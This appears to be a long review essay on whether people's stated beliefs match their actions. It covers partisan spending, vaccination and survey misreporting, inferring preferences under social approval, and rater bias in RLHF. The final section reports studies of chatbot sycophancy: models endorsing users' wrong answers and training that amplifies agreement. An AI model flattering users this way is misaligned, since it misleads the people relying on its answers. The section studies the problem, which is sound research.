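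The largest swings in opinion came later and did not seem to change spending either. Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, found that partisans' expectations shifted sharply after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but found no effect on household spending in administrative data. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports from a 2017 draft that the relative rise in optimism after Trump's first victory was eight to nine times as large as the one after George W. Bush's in 2000. Yet the draft found that by June 2017, counties that had voted heavily for Trump had bought no more cars than before.

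In a Gallup survey, Republicans did report that their spending had risen by 6% after the election. They may have spent the money on something other than cars, but the researchers found little sign of an increase in credit-card spending either. People's accounts of their own behaviour may therefore be partisan too, and asking them whether they acted on their beliefs can't replace a record of what they did.

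An earlier paper by Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, *Government Economic Policy, Sentiments, and Consumption*, estimated that political sentiment had an effect on spending close to zero. The estimate was precise enough to rule out that political pessimism cut spending in the Great Recession as much as the collapse in house prices did. But that collapse was enormous, so a much smaller political effect would still matter to retailers.

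Kamdar and Ray (2024), in *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, found evidence that partisans' spending does change with election results. In the weeks after the 2016 election, spending was higher in zip codes with more Republican voters. After Joe Biden won in 2020, Republicans' spending fell relative to Democrats' in their data on individual households. The 2020 result was weaker, and it is harder to interpret because the two parties' spending had already diverged when the pandemic began. Researchers in Florida also found that spending on durable goods rose more after 2016 in counties with more Republican voters.

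Timing could explain part of the conflict. Kamdar and Ray studied spending in the weeks around an election, mostly on goods that people buy often and can adjust quickly. A family that celebrates a victory by buying new clothes in November may buy fewer in March, leaving the year's total unchanged.

Comparing places also makes differences between individuals hard to detect. Suppose Republicans raise their spending by 1% after a Republican victory and Democrats cut theirs by 1%. In a county that is 60% Republican, total spending rises by 0.2%, and in one that is 40% Republican it falls by 0.2%. The counties differ by only 0.4 percentage points, although the parties differ by 2. Researchers can scale the estimate up, but this also magnifies the noise. Most of these studies are consistent with a modest or short-lived change in spending, but not with a lasting change as large as the one in sentiment.

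### National and personal outlooks

Partisans may mean what they say about the economy even when their spending doesn't reflect it, because spending depends much more on a person's own prospects than on the country's. A nurse who sincerely expects a recession under a president she dislikes may still expect to keep her job, so she has little reason to cancel her holiday.

*Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (Wang, Koh and Monninger, 2026) used surveys covering 12 presidential elections since 1980. It found that when the White House changed parties, partisans' expectations for the national economy reversed sharply. Their expectations about their own finances and their risk of losing a job changed far less, or not at all. Wang and colleagues offer this as the reason large swings in sentiment change spending so little.

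The surveys in their study seldom asked which party people supported, so the researchers had to guess it from characteristics such as age, education, income and region. Among respondents who had stated a party, the guesses were right only 56.7% of the time. If the parties were the same size and errors were equally common in both, the measured gap between the parties would be only about 13% of the true gap (56.7% − 43.3% = 13.4%), so a true difference of 10 points would be measured as about 1.3 points.

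Wang and colleagues allow for these errors in their model, and the errors should shrink the national and personal gaps alike. The errors therefore can't explain why only the national outlook clearly reverses, but they could hide a small partisan shift in how people see their own finances.

Other evidence suggests that such a shift occurs. Kamdar and Ray found that people's views of the national economy and of their own finances mostly move together, as parts of a general optimism or pessimism that reverses when the White House changes parties. Morning Consult's *Partisanship Colors Consumers' Views of Personal Finances* (2025) describes a split between Republicans' and Democrats' views of their own finances after the 2024 election, and attributes it more to politics than to economic conditions. But these answers can be as expressive as answers about unemployment, since a Democrat who says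 in early 2025 that his family is worse off may be expressing his opinion of Trump rather than describing his finances.

People may also have good reasons to expect to benefit if their side wins. Using survey data from 2013 to 2023, Wang and colleagues found that people who expected government policies to benefit them personally also expected the national economy to do better. A Republican business owner who expects a tax cut might spend more after a Republican victory without being biased. This may not explain much of the pattern, because in their 2017 draft Mian and colleagues found little sign that places supporting a new president did better economically afterwards.

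Evidence from Europe also weighs against self-interest as the explanation. In *Does political polarization affect economic expectations?*, Guirola (2025) studied changes of government over three decades and traced disagreement about the economy to hostility between political camps, not to differences in personal circumstances or in beliefs about policy. The study measured only expectations, so it doesn't show whether hostile partisans also spend differently.

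### Moving money after the 2016 election

Investment is a better test of beliefs about the national economy, because the value of a share fund depends directly on how the economy does. The nurse who expects a recession can ignore that belief when she books a holiday, but it gives her a reason to move her pension out of shares. She would also gain little approval for moving it, because few people see anyone else's pension account.

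Meeuwis and colleagues examined the accounts of millions of American households before and after Trump's 2016 victory in *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (2022). Likely Republicans increased the share of their money in stocks, while likely Democrats moved toward safer assets. The researchers inferred people's politics from where they lived, and used detailed controls to check that other differences, such as exposure to particular local industries, did not explain the result.

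This is some of the best evidence that partisan optimism can be sincere, at least for some people. It may still fit Caplan's argument, even though these investors were risking their own money, because a small adjustment costs little. If shares return 5 percentage points more than bonds in an average year, moving $2,000 of a $100,000 portfolio from shares to bonds costs $100 a year on average, compared with $5,000 for moving the full $100,000.

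Most of the shift came from a small share of investors who made large changes. These people seem to have held their beliefs firmly enough to risk a lot on them. The others are harder to judge because many people rarely look at their retirement accounts, so leaving one alone after an election doesn't show that they were insincere about the economy.

### Distancing and vaccines

Acting on beliefs about COVID-19 could affect partisans' lives. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and Public Health*, used location data from a large sample of smartphones to measure social distancing early in the pandemic. Areas with more Republicans distanced less, even after the researchers controlled for public policies, population density, and local cases and deaths. In a survey, individual Republicans also reported less distancing than Democrats, and the two groups disagreed about their own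 risk and how bad the pandemic would become.

People's actions matched what they said about COVID-19, which would be surprising if Republicans had played down the disease only to cheer for their side. Paying people for accurate predictions about the disease also did not bring the parties' predictions together.

The phone data can't show why people moved around. Republicans may have had jobs that they couldn't do from home, or lived further from shops than their area's population density suggests. Some may have thought the virus was dangerous and still gone to church because their friends expected them to. Distancing also protects other people, so two people with the same beliefs about the virus could behave differently if one cared more about strangers. They could also behave differently if one thought the restrictions were unjust.

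The decision whether to get vaccinated had higher stakes. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) matched deaths to voter registration records and calculated each party's excess death rate, which is how far deaths exceeded the number expected without the pandemic. Before vaccines became available to all adults in spring 2021, there was no clear difference between the parties. Afterwards, the excess death rate was 7.7 percentage points, or 43%, higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap was larger in counties with low vaccination rates, and most of it came from Ohio.

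The timing makes some other explanations less likely. If Republicans had simply been in worse health or had worse medical care, the gap should have appeared in 2020. But the Delta variant arrived in the summer of 2021, and by then the parties may also have differed more in wearing masks or avoiding crowds. The researchers counted deaths from every cause and did not know who had been vaccinated, so they could not calculate how many deaths resulted from refusing a vaccine.

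If refusing the vaccine explains much of the gap, then some people seriously harmed themselves by acting on a partisan belief. Caplan could answer that people respond to the harm they expect. Someone who thinks the vaccine is more dangerous than the virus sees no reason to reconsider, however dangerous refusing it really is. Standby rationality depends on recognising when a mistake could be serious, and a biased belief about risk can prevent that, whereas a loss on a bet is much easier to foresee.

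A refusal also doesn't show which belief led to it. One person may have accepted a false claim about side effects, another may have distrusted the government, and a third may not have wanted to explain the injection to family. Better information about safety would help the first person most.

### Voting by post and saying otherwise

In *Lying for Trump?*, Shino, Smith and Uribe (2022) checked survey answers against official records and found that some Florida Republicans who usually voted by post had said they voted in person.

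Party loyalty had distorted what these voters said about how they voted, but not the record of how they had voted. This fits Caplan's theory well, because telling a survey that one votes in person takes no time, whereas doing it can mean an hour in a queue. A researcher who relied on the survey would have concluded that Republicans made little use of postal ballots.

The records cover past elections, so they can't show whether the same people kept voting by post. Some may have decided to vote in person from then on and described this plan as their usual habit. If they followed through, loyalty would have changed how they cast their ballots as well as what they said, but more slowly.

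### Acts that other people can see

Actions don't always reveal what people believe, because they can also express loyalty. PoliSciData's *Political Loyalty Drives Economic Choices in Polarized US* summarises three field experiments. In one, workers in an online labour market asked for lower wages when the employer shared their politics. In the other two, consumers preferred to deal with people from their own party.

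The workers gave up real money, so their partisanship affected more than what they said. But accepting less pay from a fellow Democrat is not evidence of any belief about the economy. The workers may have liked the employer more, or trusted them more to pay on time. Either way, the wage they accepted doesn't accurately measure how much they disliked the job.

Social approval can also lead people with different beliefs to act the same way. Suppose Omar thinks that wearing a mask in a shop gives him protection worth $4, and Pete thinks it gives him none. The nuisance of wearing one costs each of them $1. Most people in their town dislike masks, and the disapproval of other customers costs a mask wearer $5. Wearing a mask would leave Omar $2 worse off and Pete $6 worse off, so neither wears one. If they moved to a town where wearing a mask earned approval worth $5, it would leave Omar $8 better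 off and Pete $4 better off, so both would wear one.

Omar and Pete have different beliefs, but in each town they both act the same way. An observer, or a program that infers preferences from choices, would misread Omar in the first town and Pete in the second. Omar would wear a mask and Pete would go without one only in a shop where nobody cared what they did.

Studying acts that require a greater sacrifice does not solve this problem if those acts also win more approval. A large donation or a refused vaccine can impress a group because of the sacrifice or risk involved. Researchers therefore need to vary who can see an act, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with donations to an anti-immigration group. Most studies of spending, distancing and vaccination have not been able to control who saw the behavior.

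## Inferring preferences from rewarded statements and choices

Omar and Pete disagreed about masks but behaved alike, because their neighbours' approval outweighed their own opinions. To infer what people think from behaviour like this, an observer needs to know how approval affects their decisions. Economists and computer scientists have built models that specify this effect, so they can work out what they can learn from a statement or choice and what they couldn't learn from any amount of the same data.

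### What a rewarded endorsement reveals

*Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) studies how a public can come to blame the wrong person for a harm. One example is the Dreyfus affair in France, where the innocent Alfred Dreyfus was condemned as a traitor while people publicly applauded the real spy. In the model, each person endorses one of two accounts, H or L. A person receives a payoff of 1 for endorsing the true account and an extra expressive payoff v for endorsing L, whether or not L is true.

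If a person's belief in H is p, endorsing H is worth p on average and endorsing L is worth 1 − p + v. They therefore endorse H only if

p ≥ (1 + v)/2

With no expressive payoff, the threshold is 50%. When v = 0.4, it rises to 70%, so someone who is 65% sure of H will endorse L. The same condition applies in a pay-for-correct experiment with a prize of 1.

A larger payoff makes endorsements of L more common and less informative. Suppose people start out undecided, then each sees one piece of evidence that leaves them 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% sure of H.

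| Belief in H after seeing the evidence | Share of people if H is true | Share of people if L is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/14 | 9/14 |
| 25% | 1/14 | 3/14 |
| 75% | 3/14 | 1/14 |
| 90% | 9/14 | 1/14 |

When v = 3/7, the threshold is 71%, and only the people in the first two rows endorse L. They make up 2 in 14 people if H is true and 12 in 14 if L is true, so one endorsement of L should make an undecided listener 86% sure of L. When v = 7/13, the threshold is 77%, and people who are 75% sure of H also endorse L, so an endorsement of L should make the listener only 72% sure of L. An endorsement of H becomes stronger evidence, because only people who are 90% sure of H still endorse it.

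The listener has to know v to make this adjustment. A listener who thought the speakers gained nothing from endorsing L would still become 86% sure of L.

### When a larger payoff produces a false consensus

In the full model, people speak in turn, and each hears everyone who spoke before. Eventually the earlier endorsements can outweigh any evidence the next speaker might have. From then on, everyone endorses the same account, and listeners learn nothing new.

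A larger payoff usually makes a false consensus on L more likely. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that this happens whenever strong private evidence is, in a precise sense, rarer than weak evidence. In one of their examples, the strongest evidence anyone can have favours one account by 3 to 1. When H is true, raising the payoff v from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of a consensus on L from 25% to 50%. It also lowers the chance that a consensus on L is correct, from 75% to 64%.

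In the table above, however, strong evidence is more common than weak evidence, and the result can reverse. Suppose the first person endorses L when v = 3/7. Even with the strongest evidence for H, the second person will be only 60% sure of it, which is below the 71% threshold. They endorse L, and so does everyone after them. When v = 7/13, the first endorsement is weaker evidence, so with the same evidence for H, the second person is 78% sure of it. This is just above the new threshold of 77%, so they endorse H.

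Across all possible sequences, the larger payoff lowers the chance of a false consensus on L from 16.3% to 15.6% and raises the chance that a consensus on L is correct from 85.7% to 86.3%. These improvements are tiny and disappear if the payoff keeps growing. At v = 0.75, a single endorsement of L at the start is again enough to produce a consensus on L, and 5 in 14 people would make that endorsement even if H were true. The reversal shows that the direction of the effect depends on the evidence people have, but it gives little reason to expect that rewarding a false account will help people recognize that it is false.

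The paper's more important result for recovering private beliefs is that an expressive payoff shared by everyone affects endorsements exactly as an initial leaning toward L would. People who start out 50% sure of H and gain 0.4 from endorsing L will make the same endorsements as people who start out 30% sure of H and gain nothing from it. No number of endorsements could distinguish the two groups, so the observer needs separate information about the pressure, as in the quadratic model of statements.

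### Working backwards from choices

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning uses someone's behaviour to estimate the reward function that would explain it, meaning the scores for different actions and outcomes. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey these methods, and similar ones that economists developed independently, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery. Few people choose a route to impress others, so the trips are probably a fair guide to what they wanted.

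People don't always pick the option that seems best for them, so these methods need a rule for apparent mistakes. In the standard noisy-choice model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, A and B,

P(A) = exp(V_A/σ) / [exp(V_A/σ) + exp(V_B/σ)]

Here V is an option's value and σ is the amount of noise. Only the difference in value matters. With σ = 1, a person chooses A 50% of the time if the options are equally good, 73% if A is better by 1, and 88% if it is better by 2. Economists usually interpret the noise as things that matter to the person but the observer can't see. Computer scientists often treat it as a preference for some randomness. Both interpretations lead to the same formula.

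Group approval can enter as one more term. If d is how much more a person privately values A than B, and g is the approval they gain by choosing A in public, then with σ = 1

P(A in public) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d + g)))

Suppose Farah and Jonas eat lunch with vegetarian colleagues. Farah prefers the burger to the vegetarian dish by 1 (d = −1), but values her colleagues' approval at 3 (g = 3). Jonas prefers the vegetarian dish by 2 (d = 2) and doesn't care about their approval (g = 0). For both of them d + g = 2, so each chooses the vegetarian dish 88% of the time. We could estimate d + g very precisely from a million such lunches, but we couldn't separate d from g.

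Rawat and Rust point out that scoring each option with the logarithm of how often a person picks it always explains their behaviour perfectly. For Farah, this gives −0.13 for the vegetarian dish and −2.13 for the burger. These scores would correctly predict her next lunch at the office, so a caterer doesn't need to separate taste from approval. But a program that used them to plan her dinners at home would choose the wrong meals.

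We can tell Farah and Jonas apart by watching them eat alone. With no approval to gain, Farah chooses the vegetarian dish 27% of the time, while Jonas still chooses it 88% of the time. Even one solitary meal is informative, because Farah is about six times as likely as Jonas to have the burger.

The observer has to do this for each person, since people differ in how much they care about being watched. In *Measuring Image Concerns*, Henry and Sonntag found that about a third of participants seemed not to care at all how others saw them, and another third seemed to care strongly. If the observer knew only that approval was worth 1.5 on average and subtracted that from everyone, Farah and Jonas would both appear to prefer the vegetarian dish by 0.5.

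### When the group's opinion changes

An observer who can't arrange private choices may be able to use changes in what the group says. In Tang, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating True Beliefs in Opinion Dynamics with Social Pressure*, people repeatedly say yes or no after hearing their neighbours. If μ is the share of "yes" among the statements a person has heard, the odds that they say yes are

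γ × μ/(1 − μ)

γ (gamma) measures the person's private lean. It is above 1 if they favour yes and below 1 if they favour no. Suppose 80% of what someone hears is "yes", and they say yes 70% of the time. Dividing their odds of saying yes (7 to 3) by the group's (4 to 1) gives a γ of about 0.58. They usually say yes, but less often than someone with no opinion would, so they privately lean toward no.

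Tang and colleagues prove that a long enough record of statements reveals everyone's lean, even in a group that is moving toward complete agreement. But this takes longer as the group becomes more uniform. People with leans of γ = 0.58 and γ = 2.25 would say yes 37% and 69% of the time in an evenly split group, but 98.3% and 99.6% of the time in a group where 99% of statements are "yes", so telling them apart there would take a great many statements.

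This method assumes that private leans never change and that people respond to their neighbours exactly according to the formula. But the same formula describes people who honestly adjust their opinions to what they hear while staying biased toward their original view. Estimating γ therefore doesn't show whether a person was hiding a belief or had partly changed it.

### A reward that privacy does not remove

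Kofi eats with Farah and Jonas. Like Farah, he prefers the burger by 1. He doesn't care what his colleagues think, but he likes to think of himself as someone who doesn't eat meat, and this adds 3 to the value he gets from choosing the vegetarian dish.

| Person | Private taste for the vegetarian dish | Colleagues' approval | Self-image | Chooses it at the office | Chooses it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
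| Farah | −1 | 3 | 0 | 88% | 27% |
| Jonas | 2 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Kofi | −1 | 0 | 3 | 88% | 88% |

Removing the audience reveals Farah's taste but still doesn't distinguish Kofi from Jonas. A private choice measures taste plus self-image, just as the office lunches measured taste plus approval.

Researchers can try to weaken the self-image motive by giving people an excuse. The experiments in which people avoided finding out how their choice affected a stranger can be read this way. In Kofi's case, the kitchen could serve the burger unless someone asks for the other dish, so he could eat it without choosing it. If he ate the burger more often than when he had to choose, self-image might be the reason, but he might also just not bother to ask for the other dish. Bénabou and Henkel warn that the usual ways of identifying self-image concerns can go wrong.

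How a researcher asks can also change the size of the bias. Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, compare a single decision about a good deed with a list of decisions at different prices. In their theory, the single decision exaggerates generosity more than the list when image concerns are weak, and less when those concerns are strong. A researcher therefore can't measure the image bias with one method and subtract it from answers collected with the other.

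### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Comparing Farah's public and private meals reveals her preferences only because the noisy-choice model assumes that people tend to choose what they value more. Another person might value the vegetarian dish at 1 relative to the alternative and approval at −3, but tend to choose the option they value less. They would also choose the vegetarian dish 88% of the time at the office and 27% of the time alone.

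Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can't rule out this absurd-sounding person. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

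Any reward function can explain any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because a planner can specify behaviour for every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a proof that when the right reward function is unknown, whatever a machine does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

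The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists usually do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and compare a sensible account of a person with four strange ones:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.
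- The person wants the opposite of what the sensible account says, and plans in the opposite way.

Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The first three accounts add only a short instruction to that information, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth adds two minus signs to the sensible account, so it is about as simple as that account. We therefore can't reliably distinguish what someone wants from its opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

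Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is also much longer than the first three, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants would have to include how much of each price was due to this bias.

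This last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. If people's actions do come from wants and imperfect planning, then describing these might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The three scripted accounts would then be slightly longer, since they would have to include that description too. A similar argument could be made against physics, because one could "explain" the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, but physicists still do well by preferring simple laws.

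The comparison with physics has limits. Two physical theories that predict the same events are equally useful for prediction, but two accounts of Farah that predict the same lunches can lead to different recommendations for dinner. The brain also may not divide neatly into wants and planning. If so, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might not mention wants.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

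Modest assumptions can rule out the strangest explanations. For example, if people usually choose what they prefer when a choice is easy and nobody is watching, we can reject the explanation that Farah secretly loves vegetarian food and hates approval. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions may be enough, but call them normative because behaviour can't establish them. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

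Inferring preferences from choices requires a further assumption or extra data, even when the person is perfectly rational. Rawat and Rust explain that many reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but to different behaviour once the environment changes. This problem can be solved by knowing the reward for one action in every situation, or by watching the person in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. Comparing Farah's meals at the office with her meals at home relies on a similar idea, and also on the assumption that approval is worth nothing to her when she eats alone.

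Connections between wants provide more evidence. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a 2025 paper, points out that people value many things only as a means to something else. Someone may want a flu vaccination only because they want to avoid flu, so a program that knows they want to avoid flu can infer that they want the vaccination. If Jonas eats vegetarian food because he cares about animals, he should also be reluctant to buy leather shoes online, where his colleagues can't see him. But Kofi might also avoid leather, to protect the same self-image.

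### Changing the stakes

Raising the stakes can separate taste from approval even if people always choose in public. If the consequences of a choice become k times as large while the approval stays the same, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A becomes

kd + g

Suppose one choice at lunch settles what Farah will eat for the next five days. Her taste counts five times and the approval counts once, so her total is −5 + 3 = −2, and she chooses the vegetarian dish only 12% of the time. Jonas's total is 10, so he chooses it more than 99.9% of the time. An observer who knows how often Farah chooses the dish at each of the two stakes can solve for d = −1 and g = 3. This would also reveal Kofi's taste if his self-image gained nothing extra from the larger sacrifice, because he would then behave like Farah.

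The method fails if approval grows with the stakes, as it can for a large public donation. If Farah's colleagues were five times as impressed by five days of vegetarian food as by one, her total would be −5 + 15 = 10, the same as Jonas's.

Bénabou and Tirole argue in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* that rewarding a good deed makes people doubt the motive behind it, so the deed earns less respect. Suppose the office starts paying people to eat vegetarian food. If the payment is worth 1 to Farah but reduces the approval she gets from 3 to 1, her total falls from 2 to 1, and she chooses the vegetarian dish 73% of the time instead of 88%. An observer who assumed approval had stayed the same would conclude she disliked money.

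Varying several payoffs at once can separate motives that a single choice cannot. Suppose Lena can take $3 and give a stranger $3, or take $4 and give the stranger $1. If she chooses $3 each, she may care about the stranger, or she may dislike having more than someone else. It helps to then let her choose whether the stranger gets $3 or $5 while she gets $3 either way, because only a wish to help the stranger favours the $5.

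In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) took this approach with random payoffs between 1 and 5, which allow 625 different games. They fitted a noisy-choice model with separate weights for a person's own payoff, the other person's payoff, being ahead and being behind. Most people put positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own.

Stanley and colleagues deliberately left reputation and self-image out of their model, and random payoffs can separate only the motives that a model includes. Their participants met identifiable partners over several rounds, so some of the apparent concern for others could have been a wish to look kind.

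### Modelling how people go wrong

Another approach is to model people's mistakes more realistically. The noisy-choice model treats mistakes as random, so it gives wrong results for people who keep making the same one. If someone wants to quit smoking but gives in every evening, a researcher using the model will conclude that they prefer to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann describe early work in which Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman estimated people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to the present. This method can recover the smoker's wish to quit, but only if the researcher has included the right bias.

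Researchers have also tried to learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that learning how a person plans could work better than assuming it wrongly, but that it required a less exact calculation method, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much an observer's conclusions depend on the kind of error they assume. It considers someone who is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the person's choices eventually become about as good as possible, they can generally work out the person's favourite action in each situation but not how the other actions rank. If the observer assumes the noisy-choice model, they can estimate the whole reward function, most accurately for situations the person meets often. This is possible because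 the model assumes that people make worse mistakes less often, so the frequency of a mistake indicates how bad it is. If the person never chooses an option, the observer learns only that they prefer something else.

Every method of learning rewards from people includes some model of how they produced the data, a point for which Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, cites Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan. Xing's own model adds attention. When a person compares two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first is

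η + βΔ

Here Δ (delta) is how much better the first option would seem after careful thought, β (beta) is how attentive the person is, and η (eta) is a default pull toward one option, such as a familiar format. Approval could be part of η. If there is no default, someone who chooses the first option 88% of the time may have β = 1 and Δ = 2, or β = 0.5 and Δ = 4. They may also have been completely inattentive (β = 0) and followed a default of η = 2. We can't distinguish these cases from choices alone, and a method that ignores defaults will count them as preferences.

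Uneven attention can make a program rank options wrongly even when most people choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to notice. A standard method that gives each option a single score ranks B first, because it treats B's larger margin over C as evidence that B is better than A.

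Response times can help distinguish close comparisons from careless ones. Xing analysed 31,854 decisions in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about the size of the difference, while their response times gave some information about it. These people had no audience to please, whereas Farah might order the vegetarian dish quickly at lunch because she likes it or because she knows what her colleagues expect. The speed of her order would not show which reason was correct.

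## Distorted preferences in rater feedback, recommendation feeds and language models

Companies that train chatbots infer raters' preferences from their choices, much as an observer would infer Farah's from her lunches. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters read two responses to the same request and choose the better one. The company trains a reward model, a program that scores responses, on many thousands of these choices. The reward model usually relies on the noisy-choice formula, so the kinds of response that raters choose more often get higher scores. The company then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour.

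The reward model is fitted to what raters chose, whatever their reasons. If raters chose polite responses partly to pass a quality check, the model will score polite responses highly even when there is no such check.

### Why raters might not choose the response they prefer

A paid rater may prefer a blunt answer to a polite one but be instructed to reward politeness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. According to the paper, the contractors' preferences depended on the instructions they received, who gave those instructions, and the fact that they were paid. OpenAI had asked them to reward humility about what one knows, and its researchers suspected that this was why the model sometimes hedged on questions with a clear answer. A rating given under such an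 instruction no longer shows what the contractor would have chosen without it, though following the instruction isn't dishonest.

Amina may also want to agree with whoever checks her work. OpenAI picked its contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. If Amina expects seven in ten reviewers to prefer the polite answer, choosing it over the other answer raises her chance of a match from 30% to 70%. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) describes annotation companies that put data through three rounds of checks and usually reached about 98% accuracy. Such checks make sense for labels that are right or wrong, but on matters of taste they can penalise raters who honestly report a minority preference.

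Agreement can be hard to interpret even when there is no penalty for disagreeing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons of summaries, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them notice errors, or some may have gone along with a colleague.

Paying raters per comparison rewards speed, so the summary project paid by the hour. Companies can also ask raters to explain their choices. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), raters had to justify 28% of their choices in writing, and the organisers removed more than 350 people who failed repeated checks. Requiring reasons discourages careless clicking, but it may also lead people to choose whichever response is easier to defend. Amina may also pick the kinder reply to a grieving user because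 she likes to think of herself as kind, and anonymity would not change that.

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied raters' pay, guidelines or audience and measured how far their comparisons of chatbot responses depart from their private views. These influences are plausible, given how people behave in surveys and experiments, but their size is unknown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work could also shift what raters reward. They propose a way to test this but report no data, and they note that records of raters' workload, breaks and earlier tasks are usually unavailable.

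### What existing ratings reveal

Checking whether raters score similar exchanges consistently is the closest thing to a direct measurement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, where the same person had scored both exchanges. In 20% of the pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

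In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful a request was, the less consistent raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Some of the link between consistency and higher scores may be arithmetic, since anyone who scores everything near 100 will look consistent. Inconsistency is also a sign that a rater has no settled opinion, so measuring it doesn't catch raters who hide their opinions. A rater who always picks the polite answer to pass the checks will appear perfectly reliable.

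In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the PRISM dataset to compare what 1,396 people said they valued with how they rated 29,347 language model responses. People who prioritised a quality such as factual accuracy tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it. They did not favour responses that scored higher on text measures meant to capture that quality. The survey had not asked about length, formatting or the language of refusals, but these were at least as closely related to the ratings as the text measures were.

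People may still have been honest about their priorities. Someone can care about accuracy but have no way to check a short answer, so they judge it by how thorough it looks. More specific statements matched people's scoring better. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight when scoring.

### Does training on approval teach flattery?

Chatbots often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests of seven model families in which a simple remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to endorse a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

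*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that raters contribute to sycophancy. The researchers used a language model to label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The pairs came from a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response the raters had chosen. However, no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses. When the researchers relied more heavily on Claude 2's reward model to select responses, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

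A preference for agreement can be reasonable, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an automated grader to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. It reports how much more often the more agreeable response was chosen than the less agreeable one.

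| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, people only weakly prefer responses that agree with them, and much of that preference is for agreement with claims that deserved it. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly favoured responses that endorsed their invalid moral claims.

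Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a company trains a model on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard training method, which in its ideal form changes the probability of a response y to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(βr(y))

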